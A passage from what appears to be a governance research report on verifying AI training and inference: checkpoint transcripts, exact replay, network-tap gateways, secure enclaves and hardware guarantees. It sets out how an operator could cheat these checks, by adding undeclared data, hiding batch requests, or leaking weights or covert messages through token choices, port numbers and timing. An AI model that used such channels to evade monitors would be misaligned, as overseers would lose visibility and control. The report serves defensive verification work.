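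The researchers tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens while saving 18 checkpoints. They also used published checkpoints from three models in the Pythia family, the largest of which has 1 billion parameters. They then simulated four kinds of false transcript on GPT-2:

| What the operator does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Glues two runs together | The weights jump, and the model has no memory of data from before the joint |
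| Fills the jump with averages of the checkpoints on either side | The invented checkpoints show no memory of their supposed data |
| Trains on extra, undeclared data | The weights change unusually far, and a re-run gives a different result |
| Skips some of the declared data | Too many sampled texts show no jump in memorization |

Extra data was the hardest to detect, because the verifier cannot test a model's memory of documents the verifier doesn't have. When the researchers added 5% of computer code to one segment of web text, the memorization test missed it. But the change in weights was suspiciously large, and re-running the segment confirmed the addition. The protocol also re-runs a few segments at random, because no segment would stand out if an operator added data to all of them. It would still miss modest additions to a small number of segments.

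Transcripts are therefore better evidence of how much training took place than of which data was not used. They could expose an operator that trained on 50% more data than it declared, but they could not rule out training on a single copyrighted book or on a few hundred examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a given dataset was not used as an unsolved problem.

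The cheap tests add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. For each segment, the verifier calculates the loss on four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment's data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text:

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%.

For the run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the previous section, this is about 75,000 GPU-hours at the same utilization, before any re-runs.

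It is uncertain how well the tests would work on a frontier model. A trillion-parameter model is about 8,000 times the size of the GPT-2 in these experiments. Choi and colleagues found clearer memorization in the larger models they examined, which is encouraging, but weaker memorization near the end of training, when the updates get smaller. They describe their methods as heuristics without a proof of security, and expect others to find new attacks.

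### What the checkpoints cost

A checkpoint for a large model takes up a lot of storage. With a common optimizer, each parameter might need 2 bytes for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of two running averages. That makes 14 bytes, or about 15 with some allowance for other data. For a model with a trillion parameters,

10¹² × 15 bytes = 15 terabytes per checkpoint,

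and 1,000 checkpoints take 15 petabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the operator pays $300,000 a month until the verifier has finished. This is affordable for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing and completes only a few runs of this size.

Saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage but makes each segment longer. The 10²⁵ FLOP run took 5.6 million GPU-hours, so repeating one of 1,000 segments takes 5,600 GPU-hours. With 100 checkpoints, storage falls to 1.5 petabytes, but repeating a segment takes 56,000 GPU-hours. Small differences between the original and the re-run also have more time to grow.

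The operator could instead save only the weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, which reduces the storage for 1,000 checkpoints to 2 petabytes. The weights are enough for the memorization tests, because those tests never update the model, but a faithful re-run also needs the optimizer state.

The verifier would also need about 190 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one full checkpoint. Choi and colleagues suggest letting the operator repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, so the verifier only has to re-run a short piece. That reduces the verifier's computing time, but the model still has to fit on the verifier's chips.

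### Differences between honest runs

Two re-runs of the same training differ, even when done honestly, because computers round after every operation. Adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and different types of chips divide up large sums differently. Over thousands of steps, these differences can produce a noticeably different model. A verifier has to tolerate them, which lets a cheater hide some changes within the tolerance.

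Software can force a chip to perform operations in a fixed order. When Jia and colleagues tried this, it cut the error from repeating their smaller model's full training run from about 96% to 57%. It also slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point, and it did not help with the larger model.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences altogether. The operator calculates in a more precise number format than it needs and rounds the result of each layer, which removes most of the differences between chips. When a number lies almost exactly between two possible rounded results, one chip may still round up and another down. The operator logs which way it rounded these numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

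With this log, the researchers obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both when training an image classifier from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per training step.

Exact replay makes comparison simple, since matching hashes prove that the weights are the same. It also helps an auditor locate a false step by comparing hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to find that mismatch among 1,000 checkpoints.

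But in this scheme the auditor repeats the entire run, which is practical only for small jobs. Srivastava and colleagues also left to future work the problem of training spread across many chips, which all large pre-training runs need. The extra precision would be a significant expense for developers of large models, who prefer less precise number formats because they are faster. For now, a verifier of a frontier run would probably have to accept approximate matches.

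### Auditing fine-tuning in blocks

Many companies pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets these customers audit the work. AFTUNE divides training into blocks by both layer and time. For example, one block might cover four of the model's layers for eight training steps.

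The provider stores the numbers that pass into and out of each block and sends hashes of these numbers to the customer. The customer later picks some blocks, and a secure enclave (an isolated part of a processor) on the provider's premises recomputes them. The enclave can work with only 16 gigabytes of memory because it never holds the whole model. Each block's inputs are its neighbors' outputs, so the blocks form a chain that leads back to the customer's data and to a hash of the original model.

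Jin and colleagues measured the overhead for fine-tuning on 2,048 examples:

| Model | Block | Extra training time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB |

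These figures are for a simple optimizer that keeps no running averages. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two for each parameter. Using it raised the overhead for Llama, in blocks of four layers and eight steps, from 21% to 33%, and storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes.

In the 146-gigabyte set-up, the enclave takes about 48 seconds to check each of the job's 128 blocks. Checking them all would take about 1.7 hours, although the training itself took little more than a minute. Checking 5% of the blocks takes about five minutes and, by Jin and colleagues' calculations, gives the customer a 99% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the steps. But if the provider altered a fifth of the parameters at a single step, checking 30% of the blocks would catch it only about half the time.

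AFTUNE would require a lot of storage for pre-training. Its 146 gigabytes come to about 71 megabytes per example, so at the same rate a run with a billion examples would need 71 petabytes. An operator could reduce this by using larger batches and fewer checkpoints, but would still have to store the numbers that pass between blocks at every step. AFTUNE also takes the original model as given, so it cannot show how that model was pre-trained.

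### Data that the model generates

In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own data during training. The operator cannot hash this data beforehand, so Choi and colleagues' method of fixing the seed does not work. An operator that can choose its examples after seeing the current weights can choose ones that lead to the weights it wants to report.

Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in large batches. The operator hashes each batch as it arrives and uses the hash to set the order for the next stretch of training. This fails if the batches are so small that an operator could try every possible order until it found one it liked.

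Even with fixed batches, re-running the training steps shows only that the declared rollouts would have produced the declared weights. The verifier also has to check that the model really generated those rollouts, which requires the kind of record described in "Inference records that can be recomputed". The transcript also has to include the program that awarded the rewards, or the operator could train the model towards a goal other than the one it declared.

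### Experiments and the bill of materials

A company can keep 1,000 checkpoints for each of a few large runs, but not for every experiment. Suppose it runs 100,000 experiments a year on 1-billion-parameter models. Keeping ten checkpoints for each would take another 15 petabytes, and someone would have to manage a million files produced by code that changes every day.

Exempting small training runs from transcripts creates a gap in Shavit's scheme, because an inspector who finds a fragment of a model in a chip's memory cannot tell whether it came from a small experiment or a huge run. The operator therefore needs a transcript for either. Shavit leaves open how to prove that a chip took part only in a short run.

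One option is to keep no intermediate checkpoints for experiments and to re-run a random sample of the experiments from start to finish. This takes little compute per experiment, but Jia and colleagues found that differences build up over a complete run. The method would work best where exact replay is possible. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly got identical results on a single type of chip, so a verifier with the same chips and software might not need a rounding log.

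A lighter record is a bill of materials, which lists what went into a model without showing that the training happened as described. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training platform that writes one automatically. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform then trains the model, records the software environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the list. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a file has changed.

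Writing the list took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, however long the training lasted. That added 3% to a 13-second job and less than 0.2% to one of nearly four minutes. With so little added time, a company could produce a bill of materials for every experiment.

The bill is only as reliable as the platform, because nobody re-runs anything. Vandendriessche and colleagues protect the platform by banning custom code, and so far it handles only simple classification and regression tasks. The ban rules out most AI research, which consists largely of trying new code. An AI company that ran such a platform itself would be signing its own statements, but the bill would still stop it from changing the inputs or results afterward. This would help an auditor who later wanted to know what an experiment was for.

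### Why only the hash can leave the company

A transcript contains almost every trade secret listed in the opening section's table. The code reveals the architecture, the custom kernels and usually the parallelism layout. The transcript also includes all the data and hyperparameters, and its last checkpoint is the model itself. A verifier who times a re-run on similar chips can also estimate the operator's efficiency. The only secret missing is how the operator splits compute among projects, and a collection of transcripts would reveal much of that.

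Jia and colleagues propose encrypting the record so that only the verifier can read it, which might be acceptable in a court case over a stolen model. Choi and colleagues also give the verifier the data, weights and code, and leave confidentiality to later work. *PoLO* (2025) proposes proving ownership with a chain of watermarks instead. It says that newer ownership schemes built on logging and replay still have the same problems with privacy, overhead and forgery.

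Shavit proposes that the operator hand over only hashes and keep the transcript. When the verifier wants to test a segment, the operator loads the data and checkpoints into a trusted cluster, and the verifier learns only whether they match the hashes and pass the tests (see "Sealed logs checked without disclosure"). A hash tree makes this easier by combining the hashes of many files in pairs until one remains. The operator can later prove that one file belonged to the set without showing the rest.

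If the operator shares a separate hash for each training document, a rival could use the guessing attack from the opening section to find out which web pages and books were in the dataset. The operator should add random numbers, as before, or share only the single hash at the top of the tree.

If an operator sends a hash each time it saves a checkpoint, the hashes reveal the timing of the run, much as chip counters do. The operator could hide the timing by sending one hash a day that covers all its runs, even on days when it has nothing new to commit.

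## Inference records that can be recomputed

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handled about 2 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, or roughly 330 million requests at its average of 6,000 tokens each. A verifier can re-run only a small random sample of them, and the sample is useful only if re-running an accurately recorded request reproduces the recorded result. Often it doesn't, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers when it processes the same prompt twice.

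### Why the same request gives different numbers

As in training re-runs, the cause is that rounding depends on the order of addition. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit number format that AI chips often use. Adding the first two numbers gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But adding the last two first gives −65,503, which the format cannot store, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the total becomes 0.

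A language model adds up billions of products for each token, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch, which is the group of requests that the chips process together. The chip's circuits add small groups of products in a fixed order that differs between chip designs. Badash and colleagues ran the same short calculation on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The software divides larger sums into parts, and a new version may divide them differently. It also uses different kernels for different batch sizes, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the service is.

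Most of these differences are harmless. But a model writes by scoring every possible next token, and a tiny change can reverse the order of two close scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in which a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token. The model chose a different token, and the rest of the reply diverged. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies, even though the model always took the highest-scoring token.

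### Replaying a request exactly

Cankaya tested whether these differences are random or have causes that an operator could record. The tests used unmodified versions of two common inference engines, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, which are programs that group requests into batches and run the model on them. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in several number formats.

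In one test, Cankaya ran a Qwen model ten times on each of seven Nvidia products. Within each product, all ten runs gave identical internal results. Results also matched between two versions of the A100, and between the H100 and H200, which do arithmetic in the same way. They differed among the A100, A40, L40S and H100.

Batch size also changed the results, but the content of the other requests in the batch never did. During prefill, batch size had no effect once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens. During decode, when the model generates its reply one token at a time, some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, though this became rarer as the text got longer.

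Cankaya's record for bit-exact replay, mentioned in the opening section, has these five items:

1. the chip model
2. the exact weights, in the number format the operator used
3. the parallelism layout, given separately for prefill and decode
4. the software versions and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each forward pass

The first four items rarely change, so an operator could record them once for each deployment. Recording the batch size takes one whole number per pass. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, the operator also has to record the stage and length of each request. These items determine only the rounding, so to check a reply, the verifier also needs the prompt, the reply, the random seed and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

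A verifier may not own or trust the operator's type of chip. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of four Nvidia chips. For one function, it uses a 4-gigabyte table that lists the chip's output for every possible input. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the emulator matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in one attention block, a part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. It also matched a full pass through the model on an A100. It failed on 100-token inputs on the H100, where 37.9% of the values in one step were wrong because Nvidia's library had switched to an unpublished kernel.

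Emulation may require a lot of computing power. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors before emulation overhead and at least ten times as many with it. Badash and colleagues' unoptimized simulator needs about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a desktop processor. At that speed, checking the same 3,200 requests a day would occupy about 16,000 processors. H100s running at 40% utilization could do the same arithmetic in under three GPU-hours. An emulator therefore seems best suited to settling a few disputed records.

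### Where exact replay fails

Some kernels use atomic additions, in which parallel parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run and can't be reproduced from any record. Cankaya found atomic additions in a few kernels for models whose weights the developer had compressed to integers, and traced the variation in Kimi-K2-Thinking to this compression. For a Qwen model, switching to another kernel solved the problem.

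Other researchers have found variation in more ordinary set-ups. On an H100, Qi and colleagues got different replies when they ran one prompt repeatedly with nothing else in the batch. The replies became identical when they turned off the default attention software. They did not establish the cause, and atomic additions could also explain the variation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs produced different tokens. A verifier should therefore make the operator run the same requests several times before a deployment, and reject any kernel that gives varying results.

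Cankaya's experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips. Training also requires a backward pass, whose kernels use atomic additions more often, although deterministic alternatives exist. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models.

### Accepting an approximate match

Karvonen and colleagues take a statistical approach that tolerates small differences. Many inference engines choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the operator and verifier start from the same seed, they add the same random numbers. The verifier feeds the recorded prompt and reply through the model and calculates, for each position,

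gap = (*s*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ᵣ + *T* × *g*ᵣ).

Here *s* is a token's score, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would have chosen, and r marks the token in the record. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero, as it was for more than 98% of tokens in the tests. Rounding usually produces small gaps, so a large average gap suggests that the operator used a different model or different settings.

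This method, Token-DiFR, detected almost perfectly from only 300 tokens when an operator had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens. The method worked best when the verifier had the same hardware and software as the operator. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several hardware set-ups as honest, the standard version could not reliably tell a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on their largest, 30-billion-parameter model.

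A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares short numerical fingerprints of the model's internal results. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and does not need the seed. But it shows only that the model processed the recorded text, so an operator could write any text and then calculate a valid fingerprint for it.

The table estimates how much data each method would have to store for OpenRouter's daily traffic, assuming 64 requests per batch. The text itself would add about 8 terabytes at 4 bytes per token.

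| Method | Stored with the text | Amount per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Batch sizes and one hash per request | About 17 gigabytes | Needs the exact set-up |
| Token-DiFR | One seed per request | About 3 gigabytes | Tolerates small changes |
| Activation-DiFR | 0.4 to 30 bytes per token | 0.75 to 60 terabytes | Cannot check how the operator chose the tokens |

Exact replay needs little storage because the operator can store just a hash of one internal result from the end of the calculation, which almost any earlier change would alter. An approximate check cannot compare hashes this way, because two nearly equal numbers have completely different hashes.

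Cankaya warns that a dishonest operator could hide extra requests in a batch, or use the tolerance in an approximate check to send secret messages through its choice between two plausible tokens. Exact replay can expose a false batch size, but only with the right hardware or an emulator. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, differences between the chips obscured the effect of batch size, although a change of compression format was still obvious. OpenRouter's average prompt has 5,400 tokens, so prefill would often contain no trace of the batch size, and the verifier would have to look for it in decode.

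A log could state which kind of check each record allows. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, has a field for this with three values: full, statistical and none. The reliability of a statistical check depends on its threshold. The proposal would accept prose if the replay scores at least 0.10 for similarity to the original. Replies from different companies' models scored 0.114 on average, so an operator that swapped its model could often pass.

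### What the five items tell a competitor

| Item | What a competitor could learn | How to log it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Little, since chip purchases are often public | In plain text |
| Weights | The entire model | As a hash |
| Parallelism layout | How the company divides the model, and a limit on its size | As a hash with a random number |
| Software and custom kernels | Little from public versions, but years of engineering from custom kernels | As a hash of the whole software package |
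| Batch sizes | Demand through the day and the cost of serving it | As a hash with a random number |

The chip field could be less specific than Cankaya's list suggests. The H100 and H200 gave identical results, so recording "H100 or H200" would be enough for the replay. Compute accounting may still need the exact product, though.

The layout reveals more, because the total memory of the chips that hold one copy of the model limits the model's size. Eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold at most 640 billion parameters at one byte each. Few layouts are plausible, so the hash needs to include a random number to prevent someone from guessing the layout.

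Batch sizes are the most sensitive item after the weights and custom kernels. Suppose the log shows 64 requests in each batch and 50 decode passes a second on those eight chips. Together, the chips produce 3,200 tokens a second, or 1.44 million per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost the company about $1.39.

A hash can replace any of the five items in the log, but not in the replay, because the computer that re-runs a request needs the real weights, kernels, layout and batch sizes. Hashing therefore protects the records that the verifier doesn't sample, but sampled records must still be tested somewhere secure. The final internal result can stay hashed even in the replay, because the verifier calculates that result itself and never needs the operator's copy.

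*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that already issues such receipts. The operator signs each receipt, which names the model and chip type and contains hashes of the request and reply. The request specifies the software package, driver version and seed. In the company's own tests on two H100 machines, all 10,000 runs matched. No results matched between an A100 and an H100. Faulty memory also caused some mismatches until the team turned on error correction, so a verifier should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

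Cryptographic proofs could keep the weights secret even during the check, but they are still far too slow for routine use. *Seal, Then Sample* reports about 13.9 hours of work to run and prove one inference by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the proof covered only a sample of five out of 163 parts. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights.

### Removing the batch-size field

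An operator does not have to log batch sizes if it uses batch-invariant kernels, which add up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. Early versions were slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which making one of 11 requests repeatable cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

The slowdown from making inference repeatable has since shrunk. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the engine switches between them as the batch changes. Their system finds the few values that determine this choice, six for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for a Qwen model, and fixes them before the service starts. With Detent, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into vLLM and another engine, SGLang.

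The verifier then needs the fixed settings instead of a batch size for every pass. Operators tune these settings to their traffic, so a competitor who saw them might infer whether a service mostly handles short chats or long documents, but not how busy it is at a given hour.

BlockLock and *CoRun* (2026) keep the ordinary kernels and give them inputs of a fixed shape, padded where necessary. The operator can record that shape once. Qi and colleagues found that one version of BlockLock had less than half the latency of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

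Exact replay also fills a gap in training transcripts by letting a verifier check that a model generated the rollouts it trained on. Xin and colleagues generated 512 rollouts with each of three models and reproduced all of them bit for bit in different batches. Throughput was 8% to 16% lower than normal.

However, batch-invariant kernels also remove evidence. If results don't depend on batch size, an operator can add undeclared requests to a batch without changing the declared replies. Cankaya suggests that rules could require kernels that are not invariant, so that a false batch size shows up in the results. Invariant kernels would better suit a regulator that only wants to know which model answered customers, because they simplify checks and protect the operator's efficiency figures. Rival states looking for hidden computation have more reason to keep the dependence on batch size.

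The chip field may eventually become unnecessary too. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers, which avoid the rounding problem, and reports identical results on Apple and AMD processors for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Protecting users' prompts

Re-running a request requires the prompt, which might contain a patient's medical notes or a company's source code. The log can store a hash of the prompt combined with a random number instead of the text, but the operator has to keep the text until the verifier has chosen its sample.

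Alves and colleagues encrypt each prompt and reply, and split the decryption key among several parties. Those parties release their shares only to a secure enclave that proves it is running approved software. The enclave decrypts the text, repeats the request, reports whether the replies match, and deletes the key. Jin and colleagues also use enclaves to check inference, but they allow for small rounding differences. Both systems protect prompts only as long as nobody breaks into the enclave.

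The verifier would open a daily sample of 3,200 prompts from 330 million requests, or about one in 100,000, and the operator could delete the rest as soon as the verifier had drawn the sample. Customers with zero data retention agreements might object even to that delay. If the operator left their requests out of the sample, it could hide false records among them.

The verifier may not need the other prompts in the same batch either. Their content made no difference in Cankaya's tests, so the verifier could replace them with random text of the same length. This needs testing for each model. Karvonen and colleagues note that some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert can process, which lets one request affect another.

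### Auditing token counts

Most AI companies charge by the token, and a compute ledger describes inference in token counts. The company supplies the count in both cases. Customers cannot easily check it because many models generate a long chain of reasoning that the company bills for but does not show. Companies hide this text partly to stop competitors from training on it.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three methods for auditing such counts and found that a dishonest company could overstate its usage under all of them. Each audit relied on evidence that the company supplied, so it tested only whether the company's reports were plausible or consistent with each other. Hoque and colleagues recommend evidence that the company does not control, such as attestation from secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or re-execution by a third party.

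To make an inference record exactly replayable, the operator would have to commit to the hidden reasoning as well as the visible reply. The verifier could then rerun the declared model on the recorded prompt and seed and check that it produces both. The reasoning text would need as much protection as the custom kernels.

A company could still inflate its customer traffic by actually running requests that no customer had sent. These requests would all pass a replay, so the auditor would need billing records to find them. To detect replies that the company left out of the log, the auditor would also need a separate record of the data leaving the cluster, for instance from network taps (see "Sealed logs checked without disclosure").

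## Sealed logs checked without disclosure

Re-running a training segment or a customer's request requires the operator's real weights, code and data. With a sealed log, the operator keeps all of these. The verifier holds only hashes of the records, chooses which records to test, and receives an answer in a format agreed beforehand, such as "passed" or "failed". The hard part is agreeing on where to run the test.

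Cankaya's design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is for the most difficult case, an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Cankaya assumes that each government cooperates with its companies, and that the operator's side may try to hide forbidden work while the verifier's side may try to steal models. A state that wants to appear compliant has to keep every violation secret, so the system only has to make the likely harm from exposure greater than the gain from cheating, rather than make cheating impossible.

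### One request from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer sends a prompt to a model on a monitored group of a few hundred chips. Every connection between the group and the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies the data on a cable. Stock exchanges already use such equipment. Deutsche Börse, for example, has 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture trading traffic. The prompt and the reply pass through the tap in the same stream of data as file transfers and staff logins. The tap hashes this stream in groups of packets without interpreting the contents.

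The hashes leave the tap over an optical fiber. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends one copy to the verifier and one to the operator. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides record the arrival times themselves, because the last digits of a timestamp from the tap could contain a hidden message. The operator stores the original data and writes a manifest that lists what each series of hashes covers, such as the reply to a certain request.

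Later, the verifier draws the hashes of this reply in a random sample. It sends the challenge over a one-way link into an isolated facility inside the operator's data center. The operator supplies the original traffic, the manifest entry and the five items needed for an exact re-run. At least three computers from different suppliers receive the same material: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each computer reassembles the reply, checks it against the hashes, re-runs the request and applies the agreed tests, such as checking whether the model was on an approved list.

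A computer simple enough to secure against a hostile government is too slow to run a large model. Each side's secure computer therefore sends the inputs to an ordinary AI machine but withholds the recorded result, so that the AI machine can't fake a match.

The three computers compare results before anything leaves the facility. If they find no problem, the output can be just the list of challenged hashes, which the verifier already had. If they find a violation, the output can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

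The check can also fail before it reaches a verdict. An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails outright. If the re-run gives a different reply, someone has to find out whether the record was false or the equipment was faulty. If the computers disagree with each other, no answer is released and the disagreement prompts an investigation. Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure to negotiators, but the system depends on it, because an agreement would soon collapse if every memory error counted as a violation and would deter nobody if operators could always blame a malfunction.

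Training is harder to capture because the chips exchange far more data. The taps would have to surround a larger group of chips, perhaps the whole cluster, or sit on the cluster's internal network and record a random sample of its traffic.

### What the Oxford gateway adds

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives a more detailed design of the tap. This "Secure Gateway Device" sits on the connections between a data center and the outside world to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

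An operator could hide those results in details that a hash of the message contents doesn't cover. For example, when a data center opens a connection, it picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits. The gateway replaces port numbers and similar fields with random values. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which greatly limits how much an operator can signal through packet timing.

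If one side chose the random values, it could hide messages in them, so each side supplies its own generator. Each generator commits to a number before either number is revealed, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side is honest.

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | The operator recalculates the hashes |
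| Timing device on the hash link | Operator | The verifier compares the hashes before and after |
| Random-number generators | Each side relies on its own | Both commit before revealing |
| Packet scrubber | Neither side has to trust it | Both compare its output with the agreed values |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both can inspect the parts |

The two sides don't have to trust the same processor in the gateway. This is a major advantage, because no accepted method exists for proving that a complex chip contains no hidden functions.

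Cankaya and colleagues also show how the guessing attack from the opening section could reveal a model's replies. Chat services often send a reply one token at a time, each in a standard wrapper of about 200 bytes. If the wrapper is entirely predictable and the tap hashes each packet separately, a verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and recover the whole reply by matching the hashes. Putting a few tokens in each packet isn't enough to prevent this, because a specialized chip making 200 trillion hashes a second could guess six tokens of ordinary text in a month, assuming about 1,000 plausible choices for each. The researchers suggest sending ten tokens at a time or hashing 100 packets together.

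The gateway also depends on exact replay, because approximate matches would let an operator hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Even a perfect gateway would not prevent undeclared work inside the data center or block other exits such as radio signals or power lines. The design still needs testing on real hardware. A software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100 billion. Faster versions of each component already exist. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

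### Trusted clusters

The gateway produces only hashes, so the verifier still needs a way to test the records behind them. Cankaya's isolated facility is one kind of trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues describe a simpler kind, in which the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers while the operator controls the room around them. The operator limits the cluster's connections, blocks radio signals (perhaps with a metal enclosure), supervises the staff and makes sure nobody leaves with a storage device.

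Re-running a day's sample of 3,200 requests takes under three GPU-hours, so the computing costs little. Cankaya thinks the facility could be as small as three server racks, so most of the expense would be in securing it. The target for the whole system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built one, so the actual cost is unknown.

As of late 2026, this approach is closer to use than the alternatives for rival states because it can rely on equipment already on the market. But nobody has settled how to power the facility or load new software without creating a way for data to leak. The verifier's machines handle the operator's weights, so even a few leaked bits could matter. Putting a separate facility in every data center keeps the data on site but creates more sites to guard, while sharing one facility requires a safe way to move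 the data.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing builds the protection into the chip that runs the computation. The chip encrypts data in use and, with a key the manufacturer put in the hardware, signs a statement of which software it loaded. An operator can then prove to an auditor, without revealing the data, that a certain program produced a certain result.

Both sides have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and the verifier also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that this trust is warranted, citing a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that Intel counted in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

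Encryption itself takes much less computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) roughly estimates that encrypting the traffic between an H100 and its host computer would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the much faster links to neighboring chips about 3%. These estimates don't include delays, and Nvidia's encryption does add some.

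Companies can already use confidential computing for smaller jobs. EigenAI, the inference service described in the previous section, runs its checks in secure enclaves. But in April 2025, Nvidia's version of the technology was in early access and worked only within a single server. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that in June 2026 it still lacked the interface and speed to hash all the traffic between the chips in a server. Petrie and Aarne think confidential computing may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. It also leaves a gap in any log, since an operator can run other work with the feature turned off.

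### FlexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, uses a separate processor to monitor each AI chip or small group of chips. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this "guarantee processor". The processor checks the data against an agreed rule, such as a limit on training compute, and signs a certificate if the work complies. A secure enclosure protects both chips. For verification alone, the enclosure only has to show tampering, but if the rule also restricts future use, it has to disable the AI chip when someone breaks in, for instance by applying a destructive voltage.

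The operator has to trust that the guarantee processor isn't a spying device, and the verifier has to trust that its reports are accurate. Both can trust a small, separate processor more easily than confidential computing, because its makers can publish the design without revealing how the AI chip works. Inspectors could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that most of them give. They concede that a government could probably break into the best enclosures now available.

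They guess that AI companies would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. They do not estimate the cost of a finished system.

Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unlikely for versions built into new chips. They estimate that these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips after a manufacturer started work, so even a manufacturer that started today would not finish before mid-2030. A version added to existing servers, perhaps by replacing their network cards, could arrive sooner. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to general-purpose chips that two rival states would both trust, and instead to combine devices that each side trusts separately.

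### Zero-knowledge proofs

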